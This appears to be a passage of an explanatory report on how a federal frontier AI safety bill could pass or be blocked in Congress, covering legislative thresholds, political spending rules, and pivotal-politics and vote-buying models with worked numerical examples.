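# Who can block a federal AI safety law: pivotal legislators, blocking coalitions and industry money

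## How a federal bill passes or dies in the United States

A bill becomes federal law in the United States when the House of Representatives (435 members) and the Senate (100 members) pass it in identical form and the president signs it, or when two-thirds of each chamber votes to override the president's veto. In practice, a bill also depends on committee chairs and party leaders, who decide what comes to a vote, and on a Senate rule that raises the usual threshold from 51 votes to 60. A minority, and sometimes one well-placed person, can therefore stop a bill that most members favor. Opponents need to win at only one stage, which matters a good deal to a company deciding whom to lobby and where to spend.

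This report concerns frontier AI bills, which put safety duties on the handful of companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. A typical bill makes these developers produce model cards (descriptions of what a model can do and how its developer tested it), keep a plan for managing catastrophic risks, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents. The original FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte of California introduced in July 2026, contained all of these requirements and scaled them to the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three later bills that go further and were before Congress in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations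 of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Safety advocates also care about preemption, which is when a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies asked for binding standards written by the government, not the companies, and for a federal floor that states could build on.

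### Committee and the House floor

Only a member of Congress can introduce a bill. The chamber then refers it to the committee that handles its subject, and most bills go no further. The committee's chair, always a member of the majority party, picks the bills that get a hearing or a markup, the meeting at which the committee amends a text and votes on it. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) explains that committees receive far more bills than they can take up. A chair can therefore block a bill by leaving it off the schedule. A bill that reaches a markup needs a majority of the committee, and chairs rarely hold a markup unless they expect to win.

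A bill that clears committee goes on a calendar, which is only a list of bills that the chamber may consider. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

The majority party's leaders largely decide which bills reach the House floor, and they have two main ways to bring them up. Most bills come up under "suspension of the rules", which allows 40 minutes of debate and no amendments but requires two-thirds of those voting. If all 435 members vote, passage takes 290 votes, so 146 members can stop the bill. This works for bills that hardly anyone opposes. For a contested bill, the leaders go to the Rules Committee, where their party holds nine of the 13 seats. The committee writes a "special rule" that sets the time for debate and lists the amendments, if any, that members may offer. The House votes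 on the special rule and then on the bill. Each vote takes a simple majority, so if everyone votes, 218 members are enough to either pass or defeat the bill.

A gatekeeper is a committee chair or party leader who can keep a bill from coming to a vote. House members can get past a gatekeeper with a discharge petition, which brings a bill to the floor once 218 of them have signed it, but some of the signers will normally have to come from the majority party and publicly defy their leaders.

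### The Senate and its 60 votes

Under Senate rules, a simple majority cannot end debate on a bill. A group of senators can therefore delay the final vote indefinitely, which is called a filibuster, and they no longer have to stand and talk to do it. The Senate can end a filibuster through a procedure called cloture. Sixteen senators sign a motion to end debate, and the Senate votes on it two session days later. If three-fifths of all senators agree, normally 60, the Senate can consider the bill for at most 30 more hours before a final vote. The bill then needs only a simple majority to pass, and the outcome is rarely in doubt by that point.

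So 41 senators can block a bill. Most bills face two possible filibusters, one on the motion to take up the bill and another on the bill itself, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate*. Ending debate requires three-fifths of the whole Senate, rather than just those present, so a supporter's absence has the same effect as a vote against. In December 2009, for example, Democrats needed all 60 senators in their coalition to end debate on the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law, as Stevenson (2026) describes in *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*

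A lone senator has some leverage too. The Senate saves time by running most of its business on unanimous consent, which any member can refuse. A refusal cannot defeat a bill that has 60 supporters, but it can force the majority leader to spend days of floor time on it, and a leader with a crowded schedule may decide the bill isn't worth the time.

The Constitution does not require the 60-vote threshold, and 51 senators could remove it by setting a new precedent, a step known as the nuclear option. Democrats did this for most nominations in 2013, and Republicans did it for Supreme Court nominations in 2017. The threshold still applies to legislation. In January 2022 a Democratic attempt to loosen it for voting rights bills failed when two Democrats, Joe Manchin and Kyrsten Sinema, sided with the Republicans, as Mesa (2026) recounts in *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle*.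 The question is open again because Democrats will hold 56 seats from January 2027, four short of the threshold. Greene (2026), in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?*, found them divided on whether to change the rule. Ending the filibuster would do little for them before January 2029, because President Trump can veto their bills until then.

### Agreement, veto and override

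The House and Senate must pass the same text. Often the second chamber accepts what the first one sent. Otherwise the two exchange amendments, or they appoint a conference committee, drawn mostly from the committees that handled the bill, to write a compromise. A majority of the House negotiators and a majority of the Senate negotiators must each approve the compromise. It then goes back to both chambers, where nobody can amend it, so a member who objects to one clause must accept it or vote against the whole bill. In the Senate, the compromise may need cloture again.

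The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. If the president does neither, the bill becomes law without a signature, unless Congress has adjourned and so prevented its return. In that case the bill dies by "pocket veto", which Congress cannot override.

An ordinary veto sends the bill back to Congress, which can override it with two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. If every member votes, that is 67 senators and 290 representatives. A president therefore needs the support of only one more than a third of either chamber to sustain the veto, or 34 senators or 146 representatives (Congressional Research Service, 1998). Successful overrides are rare, so a president's known objections tend to shape a bill long before it arrives for signature.

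The table assumes that every seat is filled and every member votes.

| Stage | Enough to pass | Enough to block |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Committee | The chair's decision to act, then a majority of the committee | The chair, or half the committee |
| House, suspension of the rules | 290 | 146 |
| House, under a special rule | 218 | 218 |
| Senate, cloture | 60 | 41 |
| Senate, final passage | 51, or 50 and the vice president | 51, or 50 if the vice president does not break the tie in favor |
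| President | Signature | Veto |
| Override | 67 senators and 290 representatives | 34 senators or 146 representatives |

A pivotal legislator, or pivot, is a member who could make a passing bill fail at one of these thresholds by switching sides. Who the pivot is depends on how members line up on the bill, which the spatial model of lawmaking describes.

### Reconciliation and must-pass bills

Congress has two established ways to get a measure past some of these obstacles. One of them, budget reconciliation, avoids the filibuster. Both chambers first adopt a budget resolution that instructs named committees to change spending, revenue or the debt limit by set amounts. Those committees write the changes, and the budget committees combine them, usually into one bill. The law limits Senate debate on that bill to 20 hours, so it can pass by a simple majority without a cloture vote. According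 to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reconciliation Process* (2026), Congress has considered 29 reconciliation bills since 1980 and enacted 24 of them. Presidents vetoed four, and one did not pass the Senate.

The Byrd rule limits what a reconciliation bill may contain. A senator can object to any provision that is "extraneous" to the budget. If the presiding officer, on the advice of the Senate parliamentarian, upholds the objection, the provision comes out and the rest of the bill proceeds. Two of the rule's six tests seem likely to exclude most of a frontier AI bill. A provision fails if it changes neither federal spending nor federal revenue, or if the change is merely incidental to some other purpose. Money for a government office that tests AI models might pass. A legal duty on companies to let auditors in almost certainly would not, because any effect on the budget would be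 incidental. The Senate can waive the rule, but that takes 60 votes, which would also be enough to invoke cloture on an ordinary bill.

A must-pass bill is one that Congress can hardly let fail, such as the annual defense authorization or the appropriations that keep agencies open. The Congressional Research Service noted in 1998 that a veto of an appropriations bill can close agencies and send hundreds of thousands of federal employees home without work. Members attach unrelated measures, known as riders, to must-pass bills in the hope that colleagues who would reject the rider alone will not defeat the whole bill over it. This is fairly easy in the Senate, where floor amendments normally don't have to relate to the bill's subject until the Senate invokes cloture. The House requires amendments to be on the bill's subject, but a special rule can waive the requirement.

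A bill carrying a rider still needs the support of 60 senators and the president's signature, but a "no" vote is harder to cast because it rejects the whole bill. Using a rider also gives a lot of power to the leaders and committee chairs who settle the final text, since they can leave it out without a recorded vote on it.

### The kinds of political money

Companies and investors who want to influence all this can spend money in several ways, and the legal limits differ widely.

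Lobbying means paying people to make a case to members of Congress and their staff. Federal law does not limit how much can be spent on it. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires lobbyists to register and to file regular reports on their income or spending and the issues they worked on. Outsiders can therefore follow the totals, but not who said what to whom.

Gifts to candidates come under much tighter rules. A corporation may not give a federal candidate money from its own treasury, but it may set up a political action committee (PAC), pay the PAC's running costs, and ask its shareholders, its executives and their families to donate. According to *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025) from the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces the law, an established PAC may give a candidate up to $5,000 per election and an individual may give up to $3,500. Primary and general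 elections count separately, so a company's PAC can normally give one candidate up to $10,000 in a cycle. That is little compared with the cost of a contested race, so PAC money is probably more useful for staying on good terms with many members than for deciding whether any one of them keeps the seat.

Super PACs, by contrast, may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, and corporations may give to them directly, but they may not give to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. The Congressional Research Service's *PACs and Super PACs in Federal Election Campaigns* (2024) traces these rules to two court decisions from 2010. In *Citizens United v. FEC*, the Supreme Court held that independent spending by corporations and unions does not create a risk of corruption, and it allowed them to pay for election ads from their own funds. In *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, a federal appeals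 court then concluded that the government had no anticorruption reason to limit gifts to groups that only spend independently. Super PACs must report their donors to the FEC and may not accept money from foreign nationals or federal contractors. The contractor ban could apply to AI companies that sell to the government, although their executives may still give as individuals.

Issue advertising promotes or attacks a policy, and often a named politician, without asking the audience to vote a particular way. Commonly, these ads urge viewers to call their senator about a bill. Most issue advertising falls outside campaign finance law. The main exception covers broadcast, cable and satellite ads that refer to a federal candidate within 60 days of a general election or 30 days of a primary. It doesn't cover online ads, or television ads that run in the spring of an odd-numbered year while a committee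 is considering a bill.

The sponsor of an issue ad may well be a nonprofit, such as a "social welfare" organization under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code or a trade association under section 501(c)(6). These groups can take unlimited donations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*, they have to name donors to the FEC only in connection with election ads of the kinds just described. The public does not otherwise learn who paid. A nonprofit can also give to a super PAC, whose filing then lists the nonprofit and may never name the person or company behind the money.

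Party committees became a more useful channel for political money on June 30, 2026, when the Supreme Court struck down the limits on what parties may spend in coordination with their own candidates (FEC, *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional*, 2026). The caps on giving to candidates and parties remain, and corporations can still fund outside groups (Covington, *Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission*, 2026). An individual may still give at most $44,300 a year to a national party committee's general account. But the House and Senate campaign committees, which members of Congress run, can now spend unlimited amounts supporting a colleague and plan that spending with the colleague's campaign.

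## Which legislators are pivotal: the model of filibusters and vetoes

When a bill needs 60 votes, its passage depends on the last senator needed to reach 60. Political scientists look for this senator by ordering members by their policy preferences, then working out who would stop supporting a bill first as it becomes more ambitious. The standard version of this method comes from *Pivotal Politics* (Krehbiel 1998). The book offers an explanation of why Congress so often fails to pass changes that a majority seems to want, and why the laws that do pass usually have votes from both parties and well over a bare majority.

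### The assumptions and the order of moves

The model places every possible policy on a single line from liberal on the left to conservative on the right. On a bill about business regulation, points further left might stand for stricter rules. Each member has an ideal point, the policy they like best, and always prefers policies closer to it. The status quo, the policy that stays in force if no bill passes, is also a point on the line. Everyone in the model knows where all these points are.

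The moves then come in a fixed order:

1. The median member, who has as many colleagues to the left as to the right, proposes a bill or leaves the status quo alone.
2. The filibuster pivot, whose vote supplies or denies the 60th vote for cloture, lets the bill through or blocks it.
3. The president signs the bill or vetoes it.
4. After a veto, the veto pivot, whose vote supplies or denies the two-thirds majority, decides whether the override succeeds.

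If the bill fails at any stage, the status quo remains. In the model, the median member writes the bill. This rarely happens in Congress, but the assumption represents an open floor where any member can offer amendments and a simple majority can adopt them, which pulls any bill toward the middle.

The players can foresee each other's choices, so solving the model means working backward from the last move. The median member works out which bills would survive a filibuster and a veto, and proposes the one closest to their own ideal point.

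A member with ideal point *x* who faces a status quo *q* will accept any bill between *q* and 2*x* − *q*, the point equally far from *x* on the other side. We assume that a member who is indifferent between the bill and the status quo votes for the bill.

### A worked example

Suppose each of 100 senators has an ideal point equal to their rank from 1, the most liberal, to 100, the most conservative. The median is 50.5, halfway between the two middle senators. The president is a conservative with an ideal point of 90.

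Bills that move policy to the right draw their natural supporters from the conservative end, so the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster come from senators 41 through 100. Senator 41 is the filibuster pivot for these bills. If the status quo is at or to the right of senator 41's preferred policy, that senator and the 40 to the left lose from any further move to the right, and they have the 41 votes needed to block it.

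For bills that move policy to the left, supporters start at the liberal end. Sixty votes would be enough for cloture, but the president will veto most of these bills, and an override takes 67. The override needs senators 1 through 67, so senator 67 is the veto pivot. If the status quo is at senator 67's position or further left, senator 67 and the 33 senators to the right can sustain the veto.

No bill can therefore move a status quo between 41 and 67, a range called the gridlock interval. For example, if the status quo is 62, a bill to shift it slightly left, to 61, would have 61 supporters. That is enough to end a filibuster but six short of the 67 needed to override a veto, so the policy stays at 62.

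Policy does move when the status quo is outside the interval, though often not all the way to the median. With a status quo of 75, senator 67 will accept anything down to 59, so policy moves to 59, short of the median's preferred 50.5. With a status quo of 35, senator 41 will accept anything up to 47, so policy moves to 47. More extreme status quos move further. A status quo of 68 shifts only to 66, while one of 85 moves all the way to 50.5 because senator 67 prefers that to 85.

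If the president is instead a liberal at 30 and the 100 senators stay the same, the veto threat applies to moves to the right rather than to the left. Overriding a veto of a move to the right takes senators 34 through 100, so the veto pivot is senator 34. A move to the left now has to overcome only a filibuster, for which the pivot is senator 60. The interval therefore runs from 34 to 60.

| Status quo | Outcome with a president at 90 | Outcome with a president at 30 |
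| --- | --- | --- |
| 35 | 47 | 35 (no change) |
| 50 | 50 (no change) | 50 (no change) |
| 62 | 62 (no change) | 58 |
| 75 | 59 | 50.5 |
| 85 | 50.5 | 50.5 |

A policy at 62, which was stuck under the conservative president, moves to 58 under the liberal one. A policy at 35, which would have moved under the conservative, is now stuck. In the model, a new president has a "honeymoon" because the election frees some policies that the previous president's veto had protected, and Congress deals with those first. The election frees very few policies when the new president is from the same party as the last.

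A moderate president narrows the interval. If the president is at 63, a bill that moves policy left needs only the president's signature, so the right edge moves from 67 to 63. If the president is at 55, the veto no longer matters and the edges are the two filibuster pivots, 41 and 60.

The example also shows what abolishing the filibuster would do. *Pivotal Politics*, a set of University of Georgia lecture slides, compares the interval under different rules. Without a filibuster, and with the president at 90, the interval runs from the median (50.5) to the veto pivot (67). Conservatives could then move a status quo of 45 to the middle. Liberals who wanted to move a status quo of 62 would gain nothing, because their obstacle was the veto.

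The House has no filibuster, so its interval runs only from its median to its veto pivot. The interval for Congress as a whole extends at each end to whichever chamber's limit is further out. Usually, one end is a Senate filibuster pivot and the other is the veto pivot of the more resistant chamber.

A company can use the model to decide whom to lobby. If it wants to protect a status quo of 62 from a move to the left, with the president at 90, it can ignore the median senator but needs to keep the votes of senator 67 and the senators to the right. *Incorporating Legislative Effectiveness into Nonmarket Strategy* (Volden and Wiseman 2015) says that research on how firms should try to influence policy has largely built on models like this one. But the model leaves out the cost of keeping senator 67's vote, which models of vote buying address.

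### How a stuck policy comes loose: the minimum wage

In *Revolving Gridlock*, Brady and Volden (1998) developed a model closely related to Krehbiel's and applied it to policy from the Carter to the Clinton presidency. They describe three ways gridlock on a policy can end. Elections can replace members or the president, sitting members can change what they want, or the policy's effects can change while its text stays the same.

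The federal minimum wage is their main example of drift. A 1977 law raised the wage in steps from $2.30 an hour to $3.35. After the 1980 election, the Senate still had enough liberals to filibuster a cut but far too few to override President Reagan's veto of an increase. The wage stayed at $3.35 while inflation reduced its purchasing power by about a quarter. In September 1988, 53 senators voted to end a filibuster against an increase, seven short of the 60 they needed.

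By 1989 the minimum wage had fallen low enough in real terms to leave the gridlock interval. Brady and Volden put the veto pivot's ideal at $4.00, which was 65 cents above the status quo. That member would therefore accept any increase up to $4.65, which was equally far from the ideal. President George H. W. Bush announced a limit of $4.25. Congress passed a larger increase, Bush vetoed it, and Democratic leaders eventually settled for $4.25.

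Krehbiel's version, in which the median makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, would have predicted $4.65. Brady and Volden let the two sides bargain, so theirs predicts only a range, from $4.00 to $4.65. They argue that the president's firm stand pulled the result toward the lower end. That is plausible, but it depends heavily on the estimate that the veto pivot was at $4.00. If the pivot had really been at $3.80, Krehbiel's version would have predicted the actual result of $4.25. The model seems better at showing who had to agree than at predicting the final number.

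Drift could matter for AI too. If AI systems become much more capable while Congress passes nothing, the effect of having no federal law changes, and some members who accepted the status quo may come to oppose it.

### Party gatekeepers

The pivot model leaves out parties. Magazinnik's MIT lecture slides, *Introduction to the American Political Process*, list this among the assumptions that might break the model, along with an open floor, policy positions on a single line, and the absence of interest groups and "pork" (spending projects that benefit a member's district).

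The main rival theory, by Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins, is based on parties. Voters judge a party's members partly by the party's record, so a bill that splits the party can hurt all of them. Members therefore give their leaders control over what reaches the floor and the power to punish colleagues who defy them, for example through committee assignments. According to *Setting the Agenda* (2005), the majority party has held this control in the House since it adopted new rules under Speaker Thomas Reed in 1890, and uses it at nearly every stage to keep bills it dislikes off the floor.

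The simplest formal version has two players, a gatekeeper with ideal point *g* and a floor whose median member has ideal point *m*. The gatekeeper decides whether to allow a bill on some subject. If the gatekeeper allows it, the floor amends the bill to *m*. So the gatekeeper allows a bill only if *m* is closer to *g* than the status quo is. When the gatekeeper is to the right of the median, every status quo between *m* and 2*g* − *m* stays in place.

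Suppose House members are on the same scale of 1 to 100 and a conservative majority party has a median of 75. Its leaders will block any bill to change an existing policy between 50.5 and 99.5, which is nearly the whole right half of the scale. In the worked example with the president at 90, a bill moved the status quo from 75 to 59. These leaders would never schedule that bill, because 75 is the policy they like best. A liberal majority with a median of 25 would likewise refuse to schedule the move from 35 to 47, even though 60 senators and the president would accept it.

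In the pivot model, the decisive member is usually a moderate in the chamber, someone near the 41st, 60th or 67th place. In the gatekeeping model, it is a leader who answers to the middle of the majority party, and winning over moderates doesn't help if the bill never comes up. A bill has to get past both. Clinton (2007), in *Lawmaking and Roll Calls*, notes that combining the two theories leaves at least as wide a range of stuck policies as gatekeeping alone.

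Cox and McCubbins also object that Congress holds a long series of votes on different subjects, rather than one vote on a single line of policy positions. Even a party that could never beat the median legislator on any single vote could shape the overall result by choosing which subjects get a vote.

### Veto players

In *Veto Players* (2002), George Tsebelis applied a similar idea beyond the United States. A veto player is any person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. In the United States, the veto players are the House, the Senate and the president (unless Congress can override the veto). In a parliamentary system, they may be the parties in the governing coalition. A new policy can pass only if every veto player prefers it to the status quo.

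Adding a veto player can therefore never make change easier, though it may make no difference. When all positions lie on a single line, a player between two others blocks nothing extra, because the middle player will also accept any change that both of the others accept. The president at 55 in the worked example is such a player. How much the players can block depends on the distance between the outermost ones, so two that are far apart can block more than five that are close together.

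Tsebelis's theory is useful for comparing countries and for asking whether a new approval step would make laws harder to change. It is less useful for finding a particular senator because it starts with institutions. Krehbiel's model identifies the members of one such institution on whom its consent depends.

### How well the theories have done

Krehbiel's central prediction is that Congress passes fewer important laws when the gridlock interval is wider. He found support for this when he compared the interval with the volume of major legislation over the postwar period. In his account, divided government, when different parties hold the White House and Congress, had little effect on how much Congress passed. Large winning coalitions also fit the theory, since a bill needs far more than half the votes to beat a filibuster or a veto.

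Brady and Volden's evidence comes mostly from following policies through changes of president and Congress. Their clearest case is 1993 and 1994, when Democrats held the presidency and both chambers but still could not easily pass President Clinton's program. Republican filibusters forced compromises or killed several proposals, including a jobs stimulus package. After Republicans won Congress in the 1994 elections, Clinton's vetoes blocked or weakened much of their program. Both episodes fit the model well, although researchers who rely on case histories can easily choose cases that fit.

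Joshua Clinton, a political scientist then at Princeton, ran a harsher test. If the pivot model is right, the filibuster pivot and the veto pivot should always vote the same way on bills that become law, because a bill that divided them could not have passed. In the worked example, senators 41 and 67 both vote for the move from 75 to 59 and for the move from 35 to 47. Under gatekeeping, the House median and the median of the majority party should also vote the same way on bills that become law.

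Clinton estimated members' positions from successful final-passage votes alone, using 17 Houses from 1967 to 2000 and 11 Senates from 1967 to 1989. Members who were supposed to have identical positions differed in every House and Senate. In the House, between 5.9% and 25.6% of the votes, depending on the Congress, appeared to split the chamber between the two medians, which should not happen under gatekeeping theory. In the Senate, the share that split the two pivots ranged from 1.0% to 27.8%. These shares are minimums because other votes may also have split the chamber between the medians or pivots.

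This counts against both theories as exact descriptions of Congress. They do better as rough guides, because most successful bills did not appear to divide those members, and Clinton accepts that perfection may be an unreasonable standard. He also doubts the easier tests. The average winning coalition in those Senates was never below 67 votes, which fits the pivot model but would also happen if Congress mostly passed bills that nearly everyone liked. Similarly, it is not surprising that most of the majority party votes together on bills that pass.

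Better evidence for gatekeeping comes from some state legislatures that changed their rules while keeping roughly the same members. These changes in agenda power affected outcomes, though not by a huge amount.

Gray and Jenkins (2017), in *Pivotal Politics and the ideological content of Landmark Laws*, suggest why earlier tests of Krehbiel's central prediction found only weak support. The model concerns left-right disagreements, but those tests counted important laws of every kind. Gray and Jenkins divided David Mayhew's list of landmark laws into ideological ones, such as changes to business regulation, welfare spending or civil rights, and others, such as disaster relief or cancer research. Congress passed an average of about six ideological landmark laws and four others in each two-year term between 1947 and 2014.

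Once the list was split into ideological and other laws, the prediction held for the ideological ones. Congress passed fewer of them when the interval was wider, and more of the others. Members who cannot agree on left-right questions may spend their time on other bills instead, but the correlation alone is not enough to establish that. The pivot model also explained the ideological laws better than theories based on party control of the agenda.

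Separate tests of the two pivots on Congresses from 1951 to 2014 give a more qualified result. The filibuster pivot's position explains little about lawmaking before the 1970s, when senators seldom used the filibuster and custom discouraged it. The veto pivot matters only when the president has enough public support to influence Congress. So someone is pivotal only if the rules allow them to block a bill and other members believe they will.

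Based on these tests, the pivot model gives a good first guess about what will happen to a contested left-right bill in the modern Senate, but a poorer one about what happens before a bill reaches the floor.

### When the issue does not fit on one line

A frontier AI bill changes how much the government regulates business, so Gray and Jenkins's method would probably count it as ideological. But members may not divide along ideological lines. Some conservatives worry about catastrophic risks from AI, some liberals have AI companies in their states, and the original FRONTIER Act had support from both parties. If a senator's left-right position is a poor predictor of their view of AI, the 60th senator in the usual ranking is not especially likely to be pivotal, and money spent to influence that senator may be wasted.

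One remedy is to rank members again by their views on AI. The model then works as before if those views fit on a single line. Preemption makes that difficult, because a senator who wants strict federal duties may feel strongly either way about whether states keep their own laws.

A bill that combines two issues can pass even if neither part could pass alone. Suppose 40 senators want federal safety duties and would accept preemption to get them. Another 30 want preemption and would accept duties, and the remaining 30 want neither. A bill with only duties would get 40 votes, one with only preemption would get 30, and one with both would get 70. Any 11 of those 70 could still block the combined bill by withdrawing their support, and a left-right ranking wouldn't show which 11 are most likely to do so.

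Adding an issue can also make a bill fail. Suppose a bill has 65 supporters, ten of whom care more about protecting state laws than about the bill's duties. Adding a preemption clause that wins no new votes would reduce its support to 55. When a bill involves two or more issues, there is usually no median position that can beat every alternative, so some majority would prefer a different version of almost any bill. Whoever chooses which version gets a vote then has more influence than the model allows, which lends some support to Cox and McCubbins.

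Members can also bring in unrelated subjects. During the 1988 fight over the minimum wage, Senate Republican leader Bob Dole tied the filibuster to Reagan's stalled judicial nominations. A senator's vote on cloture was then partly a vote about judges, so the senator's preferred minimum wage was no longer enough to predict it.

### When members disagree about the status quo

The model also assumes that everyone knows what will happen if the bill fails. This is doubtful for AI. Without a federal law, companies may face strict state laws, weak ones, or laws that a court later strikes down, and members of Congress can reasonably disagree about which to expect.

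Suppose again that the president is at 90, and that state laws put the status quo at 35, which is fairly strict. A bill would replace them with a lighter federal standard at 47. Senators 41 through 100 prefer the bill, so it has exactly 60 votes. Then senators 41 through 45 come to believe that courts will soon weaken the state laws, and that policy would move to 45 without the bill. All five are closer to 45 than to 47, so they vote no. The bill fails with 55 votes, although no senator's ideal policy has changed.

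Lobbyists can therefore try to win a vote by changing what a senator expects to happen without the bill, as well as by changing what the senator wants.

Senators can also be unsure what the bill itself would do. In 1988, studies warned that a higher minimum wage could eliminate up to a million jobs, and Brady and Volden think such warnings helped persuade House leaders to avoid a vote. But Brady and Volden argue that uncertainty can also help a bill when the public thinks current policy is failing badly, because members become more willing to gamble on a large change whose effects they cannot predict. By this reasoning, a serious AI accident could lead senators to vote for a bill they had rejected as too risky a month earlier.

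## What it costs to win or block a vote: models of vote buying

Models of vote buying add to the pivot model one or two outside groups that make offers to legislators. "Buying" here means offering anything of value for a vote, including lawful campaign support. The models usually assume that buyers know what each legislator wants and can see how each one votes. They also assume that buyers keep their promises, which is harder to rely on when nobody can write the promises into a contract.

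### One buyer

*On Buying Legislatures* (Snyder 1991) presents the simplest model, in which a single lobbyist with unlimited money wants to move policy along a left-right line. A legislator's dislike of a policy grows with the square of its distance from their ideal point. To win a reluctant member, the lobbyist has to pay the difference between the member's loss under the bill and their loss under the status quo.

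This example uses the 100 senators from earlier, with ideal points from 1 to 100, and leaves out the president. A bill would move policy from 50 to 70. Senator 60, who is indifferent, votes yes, as do the 40 senators to the right, so the bill starts with 41 votes and needs 19 more for cloture. The cheapest 19 are senators 41 to 59. If senator 59 costs one unit of support, senator 58 two, and so on up to 19 for senator 41, the total is 190 units.

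The biggest payment therefore goes to the filibuster pivot, rather than to the median member as in Snyder's simple-majority legislature. Senators 60 to 100 get nothing because they already support the bill, and senators 1 to 40 get nothing because each would cost more than any of the 19 senators whose votes the lobbyist needs.

A lobbyist who wants to block a bill also starts with the members closest to indifference. Suppose a bill would move policy from 26 to 46. The 65 senators from 36 to 100 support it, so the lobbyist needs six of them to switch. The cheapest six are senators 36 to 41, who together cost slightly more than 15 units.

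These prices depend on how strongly members or their constituents care about the issue. Snyder finds that lobbyists with positions far from the median generally want an issue to stay obscure, while moderate lobbyists want it to be prominent. By this reasoning, a company that wants much lighter AI rules than the median senator does should prefer that the issue get little attention from voters.

If the lobbyist can also write the bill, it will usually ask for less than it wants, because each step closer to its ideal policy raises the price of winning votes. If the status quo is already close enough to that ideal, the lobbyist does nothing.

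### Two buyers, with the opponent moving last

Groseclose and Snyder (1996), in *Buying Supermajorities*, added a rival vote buyer. One buyer makes its offers first, and the other sees them before making its own. Each legislator takes the better deal, and a buyer pays only the members who vote its way.

Suppose all 100 senators are indifferent to a bill, its supporters make the first offers, and its opponents will pay up to *W* to stop it. If the supporters pay exactly 60 senators, the opponents can stop the bill by winning over any one of them, so each must receive *W*, for a total of 60*W*. If the supporters pay 61, the opponents need to win over two, so each payment can fall to *W*/2 and the total to 30.5*W*.

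If the supporters hold *n* votes, the opponents have to win over *n* − 59 of them. The supporters must therefore pay each senator *W*/(*n* − 59), for a total of *nW*/(*n* − 59). This total falls as *n* rises, so the cheapest plan is to pay all 100 senators, which costs about 2.4*W*.

The payments have to be equal in this case. If some senators got smaller offers, the opponents would target those senators first, and part of the larger offers would be wasted.

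Now suppose that the opponents move first and the supporters will pay up to *W* to pass the bill. The opponents need 41 votes to block it. If they hold *m* votes, the supporters have to win over *m* − 40 of them, so the opponents pay *mW*/(*m* − 40). That is about 1.7*W* if they pay all 100 senators.

| Votes held by the side that moves first | Cost to pass the bill | Cost to block the bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
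| 41 | Not enough votes | 41*W* |
| 50 | Not enough votes | 5*W* |
| 60 | 60*W* | 3*W* |
| 61 | 30.5*W* | 2.9*W* |
| 70 | 6.4*W* | 2.3*W* |
| 80 | 3.8*W* | 2*W* |
| 100 | 2.4*W* | 1.7*W* |

Blocking a bill is cheaper than passing one because cloture requires 60 votes. If 51 votes were enough to pass a bill, each side would have to spend about twice what its rival was willing to pay to win. The 60-vote requirement raises that multiple to 2.4 for supporters and lowers it to 1.7 for opponents.

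But moving last is a much bigger advantage than the 60-vote rule. Opponents who move last win if blocking is worth more to them than 41% of what passage is worth to supporters, while opponents who have to move first need it to be worth at least 167%.

It therefore matters a lot which side actually moves last. Groseclose and Snyder give opponents the last move because a bill has to beat the status quo, and because supporters often have to hold their coalition together over several sessions while opponents look for chances to break it. The economists Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman called this order of moves artificial, since nothing stops both sides from approaching legislators at the same time.

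In Congress, opponents often get another chance, because a bill that clears one stage has to survive the next. Supporters also get later chances, because they can reintroduce a failed bill in the next Congress. If it ever passes, it becomes the new status quo, and opponents then need 60 Senate votes to repeal it.

### When legislators already have a view

Few senators would be indifferent to a contested bill. Suppose each one dislikes the bill and needs support worth *v* to become indifferent. The supporters' total cost is then *n* × (*v* + *W*/(*n* − 59)). Each additional senator still makes the coalition harder to break, but now also costs *v* to bring in.

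If *W* is $10 million and *v* is $1 million, paying 60 senators costs $660 million and paying all 100 costs about $124 million. Paying 83 is cheapest, at about $118 million. If *v* is $10 million instead, paying 67 is cheapest. The winning side should therefore be smaller when legislators dislike the bill more, and larger when the opponents are willing to spend more.

In the model, a buyer may also have reason to pay members who already agree with it. Fehrler and Schneider (2019), in *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab*, work through a case with seven legislators, in which three favor a bill by 12.5 units each and four oppose it by 19.5 each. If the opposing lobby will pay at most 12 units, it cannot turn any of the three friendly legislators, so the buyer need only pay 32 units to one of the four skeptics. If the opposing lobby will pay up to 60, it can turn friendly legislators too. The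 buyer's cheapest plan is then to pay about 8 units to each of them and about 39 to each of three skeptics, for a total of 142. Groseclose and Snyder call this a flooded coalition, because everyone in it receives something.

A contribution to a loyal ally, which looks wasteful in the one-buyer model, may therefore be a defense against a rival's offer.

Groseclose and Snyder concluded that the smallest possible winning coalitions should be rare. Banks (2000), in *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, reworked their model for a legislature with a fixed number of members and showed that a condition they had called necessary for a bare majority to be the cheapest coalition is not necessary. Banks also worked out the correct conditions for bare majorities and for coalitions that include everyone. Groseclose and Snyder replied in the same issue with *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and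 Flooded Coalitions*. The correction changes when a bare majority is cheapest, but their main idea still holds, and the arithmetic for 100 indifferent senators does not depend on the faulty condition.

### Adding the other stages

A bill has to get through more than the Senate. *Sequential legislative lobbying* (Le Breton, Sudhölter and Zaporozhets, 2012) shows how to calculate the cost of winning under any set of voting rules when legislators have no views of their own. The first mover has to pay legislators enough that buying any possible blocking group would cost at least *W*. The smallest total payment that does this, divided by *W*, is the "hurdle factor". It is 1.5 for a committee of three that decides by majority, because any two members can block and each therefore needs *W*/2. For the Senate under cloture it is 100/41, or about 2.4, as before.

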